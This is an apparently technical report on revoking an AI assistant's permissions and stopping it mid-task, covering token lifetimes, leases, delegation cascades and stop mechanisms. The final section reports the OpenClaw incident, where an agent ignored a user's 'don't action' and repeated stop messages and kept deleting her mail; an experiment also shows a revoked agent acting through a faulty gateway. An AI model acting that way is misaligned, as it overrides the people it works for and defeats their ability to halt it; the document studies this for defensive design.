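Halving the time between checks halves the worst-case damage but doubles the load from checking. If the family presses the button at a random moment in a 35-second cycle, the next check comes after 17.5 seconds on average, and the assistant deletes about 88 messages in that time.

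The mail service can also limit the rate of deletions, which reduces the damage without shortening the window. At ten a minute, the assistant could delete only 600 messages in an hour. Shorter-lived tokens would help little if f were large. If a service had already accepted a three-hour job, reducing L from an hour to a minute would shorten the window from four hours to just over three.

### Leases and the cost of checking

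Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, analysed a similar trade-off in a file system. A workstation that reads a file from a central server can keep a copy to avoid fetching the file again, but the copy goes out of date if someone else changes the original. Their solution is a lease. For a limited time, such as ten seconds, the server must get the workstation's approval before letting anyone change the file.

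1. The workstation fetches the file along with a lease on it.
2. Until the lease expires, the workstation reads its own copy without contacting the server.
3. After that, it has to renew the lease before it can use the copy again.
4. If someone wants to change the file, the server asks every workstation with a current lease for approval. Each one that approves discards its copy.
5. If the server can't reach a workstation, it waits for that workstation's lease to expire and then makes the change.

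A mailbox that stores the answer "this permission is active" is much like the workstation. The mailbox drops the old answer after D if the authorization server can reach the mailbox, and after L if it can't. However, the file server delays the change itself, so nobody ever reads an outdated file. Delaying a revocation in this way would leave the assistant working with its old permission.

Gray and Cheriton calculate how much traffic leases save. Suppose there are N workstations, each reading the file R times a second, and a lease is usable for t seconds. A renewal takes two messages, a request and a reply. It covers the read that triggered it and, on average, the next Rt reads. The renewals therefore produce this many messages a second:

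$$\frac{2NR}{1 + Rt}$$

Without leases, t is zero and every read takes two messages. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second, so a ten-second lease cuts these messages to about a tenth. They made up 30% of the server's traffic without leases, so the lease reduced total traffic by 27%. That total was only 4.5% higher than it would have been with leases that never expired. The measurements come from a single workstation recompiling one program in the 1980s, so the figures won't carry over to a mail service, but the diminishing return from longer terms follows from the formula.

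By the formula, the benefit of a lease depends on how often the AI assistant makes requests. With a ten-second lease, an assistant that makes five requests a second would need about 98% fewer checks. One that looks at the calendar once an hour would save almost nothing, because each lease would expire long before the next request, so the service might as well check all of that assistant's requests live. The 28,600 checks a second in the table are an upper estimate for a service that checks only when an assistant makes a request, since many of a million sessions will be idle at any moment.

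A very short lease can be worse than none. The workstation has to subtract from the lease the time the server's message took to arrive, plus an allowance for differences between the two clocks. If nothing remains, the workstation has to check with the server every time it uses its copy, but the server still needs the workstation's approval for every change. For a slower network, with a round trip of 100 milliseconds, Gray and Cheriton calculated that responses would be 10.1% slower with a ten-second lease than with one that never expires, and 3.6% slower with a 30-second lease. They considered terms between 10 and 30 seconds adequate even on such a network.

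### When the check cannot be made

An enforcement point that can't check a permission fails closed if it refuses the request and fails open if it accepts the request. With expiring tokens, it fails open first and then closed. During an outage of the authorization server, the mailbox keeps accepting the assistant's signed token until the token expires, then refuses the assistant because it can't obtain a new one.

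Shorter tokens make outages worse. If an authorization server is down for 20 minutes and tokens last an hour, with their expiry times evenly spread, about a third of the assistants lose access before the server recovers. If the tokens last 35 seconds, every assistant loses access within 35 seconds.

The revised Andrew file system, an early distributed system that Gray and Cheriton discuss, effectively used leases that never expired. Its workstations could keep using their copies of files during a communications failure, but the system no longer guaranteed that the copies were current. That may be acceptable for a text file, but if the lease were a permission to delete mail, an assistant could keep deleting mail for as long as the network was down.

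Liu and colleagues don't recommend one policy for every application. They suggest that when a permission is withdrawn during high-impact work, the system could pause new tool calls until the gateways confirm the revocation, send the calls through a live check, or end the affected parts of the task. They also warn against judging a design only by how few revoked calls it lets through, since it may do this by refusing many legitimate calls as well.

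A household could set a different policy for each type of action. If the authorization server is unreachable, the assistant might still read the calendar, for example because it reads out medication times, but the mailbox would refuse deletions and the bank would refuse payments. The CAP theorem still applies, so some legitimate requests would fail, but these would be for actions where a delay does little harm, such as deletions, which can nearly always wait ten minutes.

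### Delays in Microsoft's services

Microsoft's access tokens last an hour by default. Microsoft experimented with shorter lifetimes, which it calls a "blunt object", and found that they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk. It then developed continuous access evaluation, which follows the CAEP specification and pushes events from Entra ID to services such as Exchange, Microsoft's mail system. These events include an administrator disabling an account or revoking a user's refresh tokens.

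Microsoft aims for an almost immediate response but warns that these events may take up to 15 minutes to reach every service. Changes to group membership or access policies can take up to a day, although Microsoft has cut this to two hours for some policy updates. Someone who loses access while editing a document with others may be able to continue until they close it. Before Microsoft announced the system for Azure DevOps, a set of tools for software teams, a person could keep using those tools for up to an hour after an administrator had disabled their account (Wong, 2025).

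ERNW measured revocation delays in four Microsoft services and published the results in September 2026. Its testers triggered an event, such as a password reset, then sent a request every ten seconds until the service refused it. They did this three times for each combination of service and event. SharePoint, which stores files, and Teams, a chat and meeting service, mostly refused access after 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange often took up to five minutes, even when an administrator had explicitly revoked access. Microsoft Graph, an interface through which programs reach many Microsoft services, took anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. ERNW cautions that so few runs show only typical behaviour.

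Restrictions based on network address took effect immediately in every test. The services refused any request from an address the policy didn't allow, probably because they keep their own copies of these policies and can see where a request comes from. They don't need a message from Entra ID, so D is zero. This is consistent with the impossibility argument because the information needed for the decision is already at the enforcement point, whereas a family's change of mind still has to reach it. Changing the policy is also slow, since the new version first has to reach every service.

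Because events now trigger revocation, Microsoft allows tokens under this system to last up to 28 hours. This increases L in the formula and relies on D staying small. If the event never arrives, or the change is not one that triggers an event, an assistant deleting five messages a second could delete 504,000 in that time. ERNW found that only 7 of the 33 services it identified as supporting the system issued the longer-lived tokens. An administrator can restore the usual lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes by setting how often users must sign in.

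Those 33 services are a small share of the 740 whose tokens ERNW could inspect. Even when a service supports the system, the program requesting access decides whether to ask for a covered token, and Microsoft's own programs often ask for an ordinary one. There is no public interface for other companies to add the system to their services. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) notes that Microsoft extended coverage to Power Platform, its tools for building business applications, in August 2026. In the author's small organization, sign-in records for the previous 30 days showed only 38 sign-ins with covered tokens, across three applications.

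Restoring access can take time too. If an administrator disables an account and immediately enables it again, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to register the change, and Exchange takes 35 to 40. Reversing a mistaken revocation may therefore take longer than the revocation itself.

### Deleted keys that still work

An API key is a secret string that a program sends with its requests to identify itself. When someone deletes a Google API key, Google states in the confirmation dialog that the key can no longer be used. Leon tested this claim for the security company Aikido, which published the results in May 2026 as *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. In each of ten trials, Leon created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until Google had accepted none for several minutes. The deleted keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes, with a median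 of about 16.

Access declined unevenly. One minute after deletion, Google accepted 79% of the requests in one trial and 5% in another, probably because requests reach different servers, some of which have not yet received the deletion. In a second experiment, Leon sent requests from computers in the United States, Europe and Asia at the same time. Over the whole window, Google accepted about 49% of the requests from the American and European computers but 22% from the Asian one. Leon couldn't determine the reason from outside Google.

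This unevenness makes a quick test of a deleted key misleading. If 5% of requests still succeed, a person who tries the key once will almost certainly see a refusal and conclude that it no longer works, even though a thief who sends a hundred requests can expect about five to succeed. Leon recommends allowing 30 minutes for a deletion to take effect and watching the key's recorded use during that time.

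Google closed Leon's report as "won't fix". Leon understands this to mean that Google considers the delay a known property of the system, not a security problem. But Google's newer Gemini keys stopped working after about a minute, and its service account keys, which programs use to sign in, stopped after about five seconds. These shorter times suggest that Google could reduce the delay. Under the CAP theorem, Google can't guarantee zero delay during a network failure, but that doesn't explain a 23-minute delay on an ordinary day.

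Leon cites earlier work by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that access keys for Amazon's cloud service AWS kept working for about four seconds after deletion. In that time, an attacker could use the deleted key to create new credentials.

The table shows how many actions a program could complete at five a second if each delay reached the upper end of its range.

| Access or credential | Delay before refusal | Basis | Actions at five a second |
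|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft account, ordinary access token | Up to 90 minutes | Token lifetime given by ERNW | 27,000 |
| Microsoft account, change of group membership | Up to a day | Microsoft's documentation | 432,000 |
| Microsoft account, event sent to the service | Up to 15 minutes | Microsoft's documentation | 4,500 |
| Exchange, event sent to the service | Often up to 5 minutes | ERNW's measurements | 1,500 |
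| SharePoint and Teams, event sent to the service | Mostly 10 to 40 seconds | ERNW's measurements | 200 |
| Google API key | 8 to 23 minutes | Leon's ten trials | 6,900 |
| Newer Gemini API key | About 1 minute | Leon's test | 300 |
| Google service account key | About 5 seconds | Leon's test | 25 |
| AWS access key | About 4 seconds | Agavriloae, cited by Leon | 20 |

Most of these figures concern accounts and keys that organizations and developers manage. A family's ordinary mail account may behave differently.

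### Web certificates

Web browsers have had the same problem for decades. A website's certificate is a signed file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. The browser checks the signature and expiry date by itself, much as a mailbox verifies a signed token. If someone steals the site's key, the company that issued the certificate can revoke it, but the revocation has no effect in a browser until that browser receives notice of it.

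To check whether a website's certificate had been revoked, browsers used to ask its issuer directly, and most accepted the certificate if they got no answer. An attacker who used a stolen key to intercept a connection could usually block the query too, so the check was likely to fail when it was needed. If browsers had instead refused the certificate when they got no answer, an outage at one issuer would have made all its customers' websites unreachable.

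Browser makers and issuers have since turned to other methods. Some browsers regularly download compact lists of revoked certificates, so they don't need to contact the issuer during a visit. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit issuer, shut down its live query service in August 2025. The CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, also voted in April 2025 to reduce the maximum life of a certificate in stages from 398 days to 47. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will reach 47 in March 2029.

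Even 47 days is far longer than the hour that a typical access token lasts. Replacing a certificate takes more work than replacing a token, because the issuer has to reconfirm who controls the website's name and the site has to install the new file. Automation has made this easier, and since January 2026 Let's Encrypt has offered all its users certificates that last about six days. The Forum's rules don't require certificates this short-lived to carry revocation information. If someone steals the key to one of them, browsers may keep accepting the certificate until it expires.

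## Revoking delegated permissions and confirming that none remains

An assistant often delegates a permission, passing some or all of it to another agent, process or service, before anyone revokes it. The recipient may be able to keep acting after the original permission ends. The person revoking it therefore has to decide which delegated permissions should end too, and needs a way to check whether they have.

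### How one grant multiplies

Suppose the family asks its assistant to get a leaking roof repaired. The assistant starts a sub-agent, a second agent that works on its behalf, to collect quotes by email. It also schedules a weekly reminder to the roofers, queues a message to the insurer for the next morning and reserves scaffolding with a rental firm. At 8 p.m. the family withdraws all of the assistant's access.

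Zhu and Wang use the word "carrier" for anything that can preserve, transmit or exercise a permission. By eight o'clock, the assistant has created several:

| Carrier | In the example | Why it can outlast the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent | The agent collecting quotes | It runs as its own process and may hold its own credential |
| Derived token | The sub-agent's token for the mailbox | Cancelling the assistant's token may not cancel tokens derived from it |
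| Queued job | The message to the insurer | The mail service accepted it before eight and may not check the permission again |
| Scheduled task | The weekly reminder | It creates new work every Monday, long after the run that set it up |
| Reservation | The scaffolding | The rental firm can turn it into an order without a new request from the assistant |
| Cached decision | A server's stored answer that the sub-agent may read mail | The server reuses the answer until it expires |

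Scheduled tasks are easy to overlook because the queue can be empty when someone checks it on Sunday, and a task can still add a new message on Monday.

Copying a grant can also multiply the total it allows. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that may spend 100 units and creates two successors. If each successor inherits the whole grant, together they can spend 200 units while each stays within its limit. Similarly, a harness that gave two sub-agents a budget of 200 euros each would allow 400 euros in total, though the bank's own limit of 200 euros would still hold.

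The same paper warns that restoring an earlier version of an agent's software may revive its old identity and the permission granted to it. Zhu and Wang propose treating a restored copy as a new agent that needs a new authorization. Similarly, when Michael and Roesner reopened old Claude Cowork sessions, the sessions still had their folder access.

### What should end with the grant

Whether revoking someone's permissions should also remove those they passed on depends on the reason for revoking. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, compare two employees who have passed permissions on to colleagues. If an employee moves to another post, the colleagues should keep their permissions, but if she has abused her rights, the company should remove the permissions she passed on as well. A family that merely switches to another assistant may likewise want the weekly reminder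 to continue, but a family whose assistant followed instructions in a malicious email will want everything removed.

Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, classified the ways of revoking a permission by three choices:

- **Propagation.** A local revocation removes the permission only from the direct recipient. A global revocation also removes it from everyone to whom the recipient passed it on.
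- **Dominance.** A weak revocation leaves in place any permission that the recipient holds from someone else. A strong revocation removes that one too, provided that the other grantor's authority depends on the person revoking.
- **Resilience.** A deletion removes the grant, and another person can grant the permission again at once. A negative revocation adds a prohibition, which overrules any new grant until someone lifts it.

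The three choices have two options each, which makes eight revocation schemes. The Disconnect button on a consumer assistant deletes the permission but does not prohibit a new one, so anyone with access to the account can reconnect the assistant a minute later through the consent screen. When an Elastic administrator revokes a client, users cannot reconnect through that client, which is closer to a prohibition. The difference matters more for agents than for people, because an agent that loses access in the middle of a task may ask for it again.

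Databases have long offered such schemes. According to Vertica's *Privilege ownership chains*, when a user loses the right to pass on a privilege, everyone who received the privilege from that user loses it. If several people granted the same privilege to one user, each of them normally has to revoke it before the user loses it completely. Under the classification, this is a global but weak revocation.

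Cramer and Casini found faults in the original definitions that can leave someone with access they should not have, or without access they should have. One fault makes the result of a revocation depend on timing. Suppose that Anna, one of the parents, separately authorizes her assistant and a bill-paying helper. Later, she revokes the assistant's permission with a strong global deletion at almost the same moment that the assistant authorizes the helper too. The helper loses even the permission Anna gave it directly if the assistant acts just before her, but keeps that permission if the assistant acts just after. Agents can delegate many times a minute, so such close timing is probably more common among them than among office workers.

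Another fault is that a strong deletion leaves nothing to reverse. Anna might let a security program revoke permissions, and the program might malfunction and delete her assistant's access to the calendar. If she then takes away the program's right to revoke, the assistant's access does not return, and she has to grant it again. Cramer and Casini would instead record the program's decision as a prohibition, which would lapse when the program lost that right, and Anna's original grant would apply again.

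### Cascades and single links

A cascade starts at one agent and revokes everything below it. OAuth's existing revocation request leaves sub-agents' tokens valid when an agent above them loses its token. The draft by Chen and Su would add a request that specifies an agent and a cascade depth, where −1 means no depth limit and 0 means only the named agent. In the draft's sample response, one request revokes the named agent, three sub-agents and 15 tokens. The draft does not define how the authorization server learns which sub-agents exist.

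Revoking permissions by naming an agent works well if every agent has a single parent. But suppose Anna's and Ben's assistants have both authorized the same bill-paying helper, which in turn uses a payment agent. Anna no longer wants her assistant to use the helper, but Ben still wants his to.

Under Chen and Su's draft, a request that names the helper would revoke it for Ben too, and an unlimited cascade would also revoke the payment agent. Anna's change of mind would then leave Ben's electricity bill unpaid. The request can be narrowed to certain scopes, but these belong to the helper as a whole, so Ben would lose them as well.

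Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that a revocation should name a link, meaning one delegation from one agent to another. They draw the delegations as a graph G, with an agent at each point and an arrow for each link. The graph starts from roots, which are the sources of authority that everyone recognizes, here Anna and Ben. An agent keeps its permission as long as at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a root. If someone revokes the link e, the agents that should lose their permission are

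$$T(e, G) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

where reach(G) is the set of agents that a path from a root can reach, and the backslash means "without". In other words, an agent loses its permission only if every path to it used the revoked link.

1. Before the revocation, paths from both Anna and Ben reach the helper and the payment agent.
2. Anna's assistant withdraws its link to the helper.
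3. The path from Ben still reaches the helper and, through it, the payment agent.
4. The set T is therefore empty. Both agents keep working, and only the link from Anna's assistant is gone.

A cascade would have cut off two agents that Ben was entitled to use, an error Liu, Yu and Jiang call over-revocation. The opposite error, under-revocation, is a security problem. Suppose Ben had never authorized the helper, and another company runs the payment agent. Both agents should then lose their permission when Anna's assistant withdraws, but a cascade that follows only the first company's records would stop at the helper.

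Software needs to process simultaneous revocations together. If Anna and Ben both withdraw from the helper in the same minute, and the software works out each revocation separately from the same starting graph, it finds each time that the other parent's path survives. It therefore revokes nothing, even though no path is left. In a test of 39,991 sets of revocations on randomly generated graphs, combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of sets. The test included only sets of links that led to a shared agent, so the rate among ordinary revocations would be lower.

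#### How often the methods differ

To compare the methods, Liu, Yu and Jiang ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building multi-agent programs, and repeated each one 20 times. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent got permission from more than one other agent. They then withdrew 1,960 links one at a time. A full cascade revoked exactly the right agents in 35.7% of these cases, and a cascade limited to one company's records did so in 49.0%. In 320 cases, the agent at the end of the link had another valid source of permission, but the full cascade cut it off every time.

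VERA's perfect score in this comparison is not evidence for it, because its formula defines the right answer. The evidence is how often the simpler methods gave a different answer, but the researchers designed the workflows used in the comparison. They also extracted 47 graphs from 28 public LangGraph applications, and 31 of the graphs had a step with more than one predecessor. This suggests that sharing is common in real programs, although the graphs show the order in which steps run, not who authorized whom.

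The formula requires a complete graph, but each company may have only part of it. VERA therefore has each agent's operator sign a full list of the delegations that the agent has accepted. If Anna's provider left out Ben's link to make the helper look cut off, a service checking the claim would find the missing link in the helper's signed list. The prototype rejected all 40 forgeries of this kind. The check can still fail if an operator signs a false list. For a graph of 2,000 agents, working out the set took about two milliseconds, and checking the signatures took just under half a second. A service has to do this only when a revocation arrives, not at every request from an agent.

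### Work already under way at a shared helper

VERA determines whether the helper keeps its permission, but not what should happen to a payment for Anna's piano lessons that the helper queued before she withdrew. The helper may still pay bills for Ben, so a check of the helper's permission alone would let Anna's payment through.

Zhu and Wang deal with this by recording whose authority each piece of work could rest on and whose it actually uses. If either parent's consent is enough for a payment, the record lists two alternatives, {Anna} and {Ben}. If the payment needs both parents, it lists a single combination, {Anna, Ben}. The record also shows which alternative the helper selected, in this case {Anna}.

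When Anna withdraws, every piece of work that uses her authority has to end, unless the system moves it to another sufficient authority. The mere fact that Ben could have authorized the payment doesn't count. Otherwise the helper could keep using Anna's withdrawn permission under Ben's name, which Zhu and Wang call laundering. The move, or rebind, has to meet several conditions:

1. Ben's permission is sufficient by itself and still current.
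2. The system makes a new authorization decision under Ben's permission.
3. The remaining work stays exactly the same, so a 40-euro payment to the piano teacher can't become a larger one.
4. The system replaces the old authority with the new one in a single step and records a receipt that it can use only once.

Whether Ben sees an approval request depends on the rules for that new decision. If the payment needed both parents from the start, there is no other authority to move it to, and it can't go ahead under the old one. VERA's formula doesn't cover such joint permissions, because it treats one valid path as always enough.

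### Credentials that lapse without a signal

All these methods require the revocation to reach whoever checks the permission. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, starts from agents that create swarms of sub-agents and ties their credentials to a regular signal called a heartbeat. If the signal stops, the credentials of all the agents below expire. A simple version could work as follows:

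1. Every 10 seconds, the family's control program signs a short message containing the current time.
2. The assistant passes this message down to its sub-agents, which show the newest one with each request.
3. The mailbox refuses a request if the message is more than 30 seconds old.
4. To revoke the permission, the family's program stops signing.

The mailbox does not need to receive a revocation notice, so a network failure cannot prolong the permission. This works much like Gray and Cheriton's leases. L in the exposure window formula is at most 30 seconds, however long a notice would have taken to arrive.

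This limit depends on every agent using the same original signal. If each agent instead signs its own heartbeat for the agents below it and continues until its own credential expires, the delays add up. The assistant can send a last heartbeat 30 seconds after the family's program stops, and its sub-agent can send one 30 seconds after that, so an agent three levels down could keep working for 90 seconds after the program stops.

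The method also revokes permissions whenever the signal is interrupted. If the control program runs on a phone and the battery dies, all the sub-agents stop within half a minute, including the one reading out medication times. Because the signal covers everything below it, the family needs a separate signal for each sub-agent it might want to stop individually.

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of a related design on a single computer. The runtime let 16 processes of a scientific simulation run only while a hardware device kept signing heartbeats. When the experimenters detached the device, a monitoring program that checked it about once a second raised an alarm, and the runtime killed all 16 processes. The first ended after 293 milliseconds, compared with 285 milliseconds and 1.2 seconds in earlier runs. The design can also stop agents by mistake. During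 development, 16 agents started at once and each tried to use the device. Its responses got lost and all 16 agents halted, even though the device was genuine and working.

After a heartbeat expires, the family knows when the last credential should have lapsed, but it receives no report that any service has actually refused a request. Liu and colleagues simulated ten ways of distributing revocations, using settings of 10 and 30 seconds from Deochake's paper. Heartbeats failed the comparison, in part because they lacked such reports and needed 12 messages per gateway, more than the 8.1 the researchers allowed. The simulation used simplified models of each method, so its results are weak evidence of how Deochake's own software would perform.

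### Why delivery receipts can't settle it

Liu and colleagues distinguish six stages, C0 to C5. The evidence for each stage comes from a different place, so an authorization server alone can't report on all of them.

| Stage | What has happened | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The issuer |
| C1 | The transmitter has queued a signed message about it | The transmitter |
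| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message | The transmitter's delivery record |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the message | The receiver |
| C4 | Every gateway has stored the refusal and sent a receipt | Each gateway |
| C5 | No guarded effect has come through any gateway during the observation period | The systems where effects would appear, such as a file store |

In the sample response from Chen and Su's draft, "completed" accompanies counts of 15 revoked tokens and 15 notifications sent, which correspond to the early stages of revocation. The draft has no provision for receipts from the services that check the tokens, so "completed" doesn't confirm that those services have stopped accepting them.

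Liu and colleagues prove that no amount of evidence from C0 to C3 can show that a revocation is complete. The argument compares two situations:

1. In both, the issuer records the same revocation, the transmitter sends the same message, and the receiver acknowledges and stores it.
2. In one situation, the receiver passes the order to every gateway, and the gateways refuse all later calls.
3. In the other, the order fails to reach one gateway. That gateway still has the old permission in its cache and lets a call through.
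4. An observer who sees only the first four stages sees exactly the same thing in both, and so has to give the same answer.
5. The answer "complete" is wrong in the second situation. The answer "not complete" fails to recognize the first.

Gilbert and Lynch's proof works in much the same way. According to Liu and colleagues, the exceptions are when the observer has evidence from the gateways and the effects, or can make a stronger assumption about timing or about gateways that fail closed. A credential with a strict lifetime allows such an assumption. If every gateway is certain to refuse the old token after an hour, the observer can wait an hour and doesn't need a receipt, though actions accepted before then may still have to finish.

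#### The gateway experiment

Liu and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *VERA*, rented 16 servers from Amazon to show the gap on real machines. Eight of the servers were gateways that checked an agent's calls before passing them to a file store or a database. Keycloak, an open-source sign-in manager, issued the revocations and sent them to two receivers, each responsible for passing them on to four gateways.

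In each round, the researchers ended a session in Keycloak and then sent the same 225 calls through the gateways. They did this under three conditions:

- With normal delivery, the gateways refused all 225 calls.
- For the fault, the researchers set a firewall rule on one receiver that blocked only its messages to its own four gateways. The receiver still acknowledged the revocation and stored it. Its gateways accepted all 112 calls assigned to them, and all 112 took effect.
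- After the researchers removed the rule, the gateways received the order and again refused every call.

The researchers counted effects directly in the file store and the database, so the result doesn't depend on what the gateways reported. They ran 30 rounds, then set up another 16 servers and ran 30 more. The numbers were identical in all 60 rounds.

This consistency does not indicate statistical strength, because the researchers imposed the fault and the layout determined in advance what share of calls it would affect. The blocked receiver handled 112 of the 225 calls, and a different assignment would have produced a different percentage. The experiment shows what happens when this part of the path fails, but not how often it fails in practice.

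A second route for the message would not necessarily have helped. Keycloak can also let receivers request their messages, but once a receiver acknowledges a message, Keycloak treats it as delivered and no longer holds it for collection. A repair has to start from the missing gateway receipts or use a separate record that gateways can read. In the simulation, sending revocations directly and letting gateways repair gaps from other gateways and a shared log reduced outdated calls to 0.9 per gateway when a fifth of the direct messages were blocked, compared with 50.5 when gateways regularly checked a log. When half of the messages were blocked, the repair method let through only 1.7 outdated calls per gateway but exceeded the researchers' traffic limit.

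#### A live agent

The 225 calls came from a fixed list, so a further experiment used an agent that chose its own actions. The agent ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small 2025 model, and worked on ten file and database tasks. The researchers revoked its permission after its first tool call finished but before the agent saw the result. They ran each task twice with normal delivery and twice with the fault.

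With normal delivery, the agent made 31 more calls. The gateways refused all of them, and nothing changed in the files or the database. With the fault, it made 344 more calls, which all got through and produced 145 effects. The agent evidently gave up sooner when it met refusals, so the number of calls in the two conditions can't be compared directly. Across 60 runs, some without any revocation, it completed the task correctly only 4 times. The experiment shows that an agent that has lost its permission will keep changing things if a gateway lets it, but not how much a more capable agent would change.

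Even gateway receipts can be misleading on their own. Liu and colleagues applied three rules to eight prepared cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. A rule that treated a revocation as complete once the receiver had stored it wrongly approved the other seven. A rule that required all gateway receipts wrongly approved five, including cases in which an effect had occurred before the last receipt arrived. Their full rule made no errors, but the researchers wrote both the rule and the cases. The full rule also covers only gateways listed beforehand. If the family forgot that the assistant had a second route to the mailbox, the software could report a complete revocation while that route stayed open.

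### Finished, not finished or impossible to determine

Gateways in a single system can follow a common procedure, but the mail service, insurer, rental firm and bank involved in the roof repair don't share one. Zhu and Wang ask what would have to be true before anyone could say that a withdrawn permission can no longer cause an effect at any of them, a state they call quiescence. It concerns only one person's withdrawn grant, so the helper can be quiescent with respect to Anna while still working on Ben's bills.

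Their protocol goes through these steps:

1. A central record retires Anna's grant. From then on, nobody can create new permissions from it.
2. Each service sets up its own barrier, after which it refuses any action under the old grant.
3. Each service accounts for the actions that it accepted before its barrier, with a receipt for each one, and reports whether any work remains.
4. A coordinator matches the messages that the services sent to one another.
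5. A separate program checks the evidence and gives a verdict.

Step 4 is necessary because the services' reports can all be correct when made and still miss a job in transit. Suppose the assistant's task queue reports that it has sent nothing, and then passes a job to the rental firm. If the rental firm reports just before the job arrives, it will also report nothing, and neither report will include the job. Zhu and Wang therefore give every message between services its own identifier, and each message must end in an acceptance, a refusal or an enforced expiry. Comparing the total numbers of messages sent and received isn't enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

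The verdict can take three forms:

| Verdict | When the checker gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finished ("quiescent") | All services have reported, all barriers are in place, and nothing is unaccounted for | The mail service has deleted the queued message and the bank refuses the card |
| Not finished ("not quiescent") | The evidence shows something that can still act, or an action accepted after a barrier | The weekly reminder is still on the schedule |
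| Cannot be determined ("indeterminate") | Nothing is known to be active, but some evidence is missing, outdated or contradictory | The rental firm has answered only "cancellation request received" |

A known problem takes precedence over missing information. If the reminder is still active and the rental firm has not replied, the verdict is "not finished", because the family already has something to fix. A timeout, repeated attempts or the agent's own claim that it has stopped cannot change a verdict to "finished".

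Zhu and Wang tested the protocol in 17 small cases on one computer. In each of the main comparisons, a worker program had already scheduled an action under the old grant. When the researchers only cancelled the task, the worker acknowledged the cancellation, but the action still took effect in both runs. The action also took effect when they retired the grant in the central record but set up no barrier where the action would occur. With the barrier, the action failed, even after a restart. All 17 cases produced the results the researchers had specified. The actions were harmless entries in a local file, and no outside service took part, so the test confirms the protocol's logic but doesn't show that mail services or banks could supply the evidence.

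Getting that evidence is the main obstacle. Suppose the rental firm offers no list of open reservations and no way to set a barrier. It may have dropped the scaffolding reservation, or it may be going to confirm the order on Thursday, and its reply to the family is the same either way. A checker that answered "finished" would be wrong in the second case, and one that always withheld that answer would never recognize the first. Zhu and Wang prove that no observer can avoid this problem, so one service that doesn't provide the evidence is enough to prevent a positive verdict for the whole repair, no matter how thoroughly the mail service and the bank have reported.

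The checker could determine whether the reservation is closed if the rental firm provided a reliable way to look it up, a block on confirming it later, a final receipt or an expiry time that the firm enforces. For example, if the firm enforces an expiry time of noon on Friday, the checker can count the reservation as closed from then on. If the firm provides none of these, the checker cannot tell whether the reservation is closed, however long the family waits.

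## Stopping an assistant in the middle of a task

A person who sees an assistant doing the wrong thing usually wants to stop it first and deal with its permissions later. Suppose the household assistant is tidying the family's mailbox and starts deleting messages from the school. Someone in the family can stop it in four ways, each of which relies on a different part of the system. They can type "stop" into the conversation, press a Stop button, kill the program on the computer where it runs, or have a gate outside the assistant block its actions.

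### What each kind of stop depends on

When a user types "stop", the message has no effect until the harness delivers it to the model. According to Joshi, a harness can hold a message that arrives while the model is working until the current turn ends, or add it to the next request it sends to the model. In the first case, a model that is deleting emails may not receive "stop" until it has deleted the last one. In the second, the model receives the message sooner but may not comply.

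A Stop button sends a command to the harness, the software that sends every request to the model and starts every tool. The command doesn't have to go through the model. If the harness checks for the command only once per step, another tool can still start after the user presses Stop. Checking before every model request and tool call prevents this. The harness also needs a way to end a tool that is already running, and a Stop button on a phone works only if the phone can connect to the machine running the harness.

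Killing the process bypasses the harness's own logic, because the operating system ends the program whatever it is doing. This requires control of the machine, which a family has over its own computer but not over a provider's servers. Commands that the harness starts run as separate processes and can continue after it ends. When Joshi killed a harness during a 30-second command, the command also stopped in all three trials. But in 15 of 88 test runs, processes started by the harness's tools were still running a second after the harness exited.

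Killing an assistant can also leave it unclear whether its last action went through. Joshi's harness logs each action that has side effects before starting it. After a restart, the harness can flag the outcome to the model as unknown and instruct it to check before repeating the action.

An outside gate is a separate program that every action must pass through before it reaches the mailbox or the bank. To stop the assistant, the gate blocks the actions that the model and the harness submit but leaves both running, much like the broker that holds a mailbox's credential. This works only if the assistant has no other way to reach the mailbox or the bank.

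### The OpenClaw inbox incident

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people can run on their own computers and direct through a messaging app. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, posted that it had started deleting her email and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes one of her screenshots. Together with a later exchange quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, they give this sequence:

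1. Yue had tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it had worked well.
2. She then gave it her real inbox and asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to."
3. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the summarizing of older conversation. Yue says that the agent lost her instruction at this point.
4. The agent began running commands to delete mail in bulk. A comment in one of them announced a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February except what was on a keep list.
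5. At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop and do nothing, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The commands continued.
6. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed all the processes on it.
7. When she confronted the agent afterwards, it replied "I violated it", apologized and promised that it wouldn't happen again.

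This account comes entirely from Yue's posts and screenshots. The screenshots support the claim that the agent ignored Yue's messages and kept running commands, but they can't show what the summary contained. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* presents compaction as what Yue believes happened. The agent's admission adds little evidence, because Yue had just told it what it had done wrong. Its promise could also be lost if the harness later summarizes the conversation.

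Accounts of the damage differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which lists a single news report, says the agent "attempted" to delete emails. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary, says the agent deleted hundreds.

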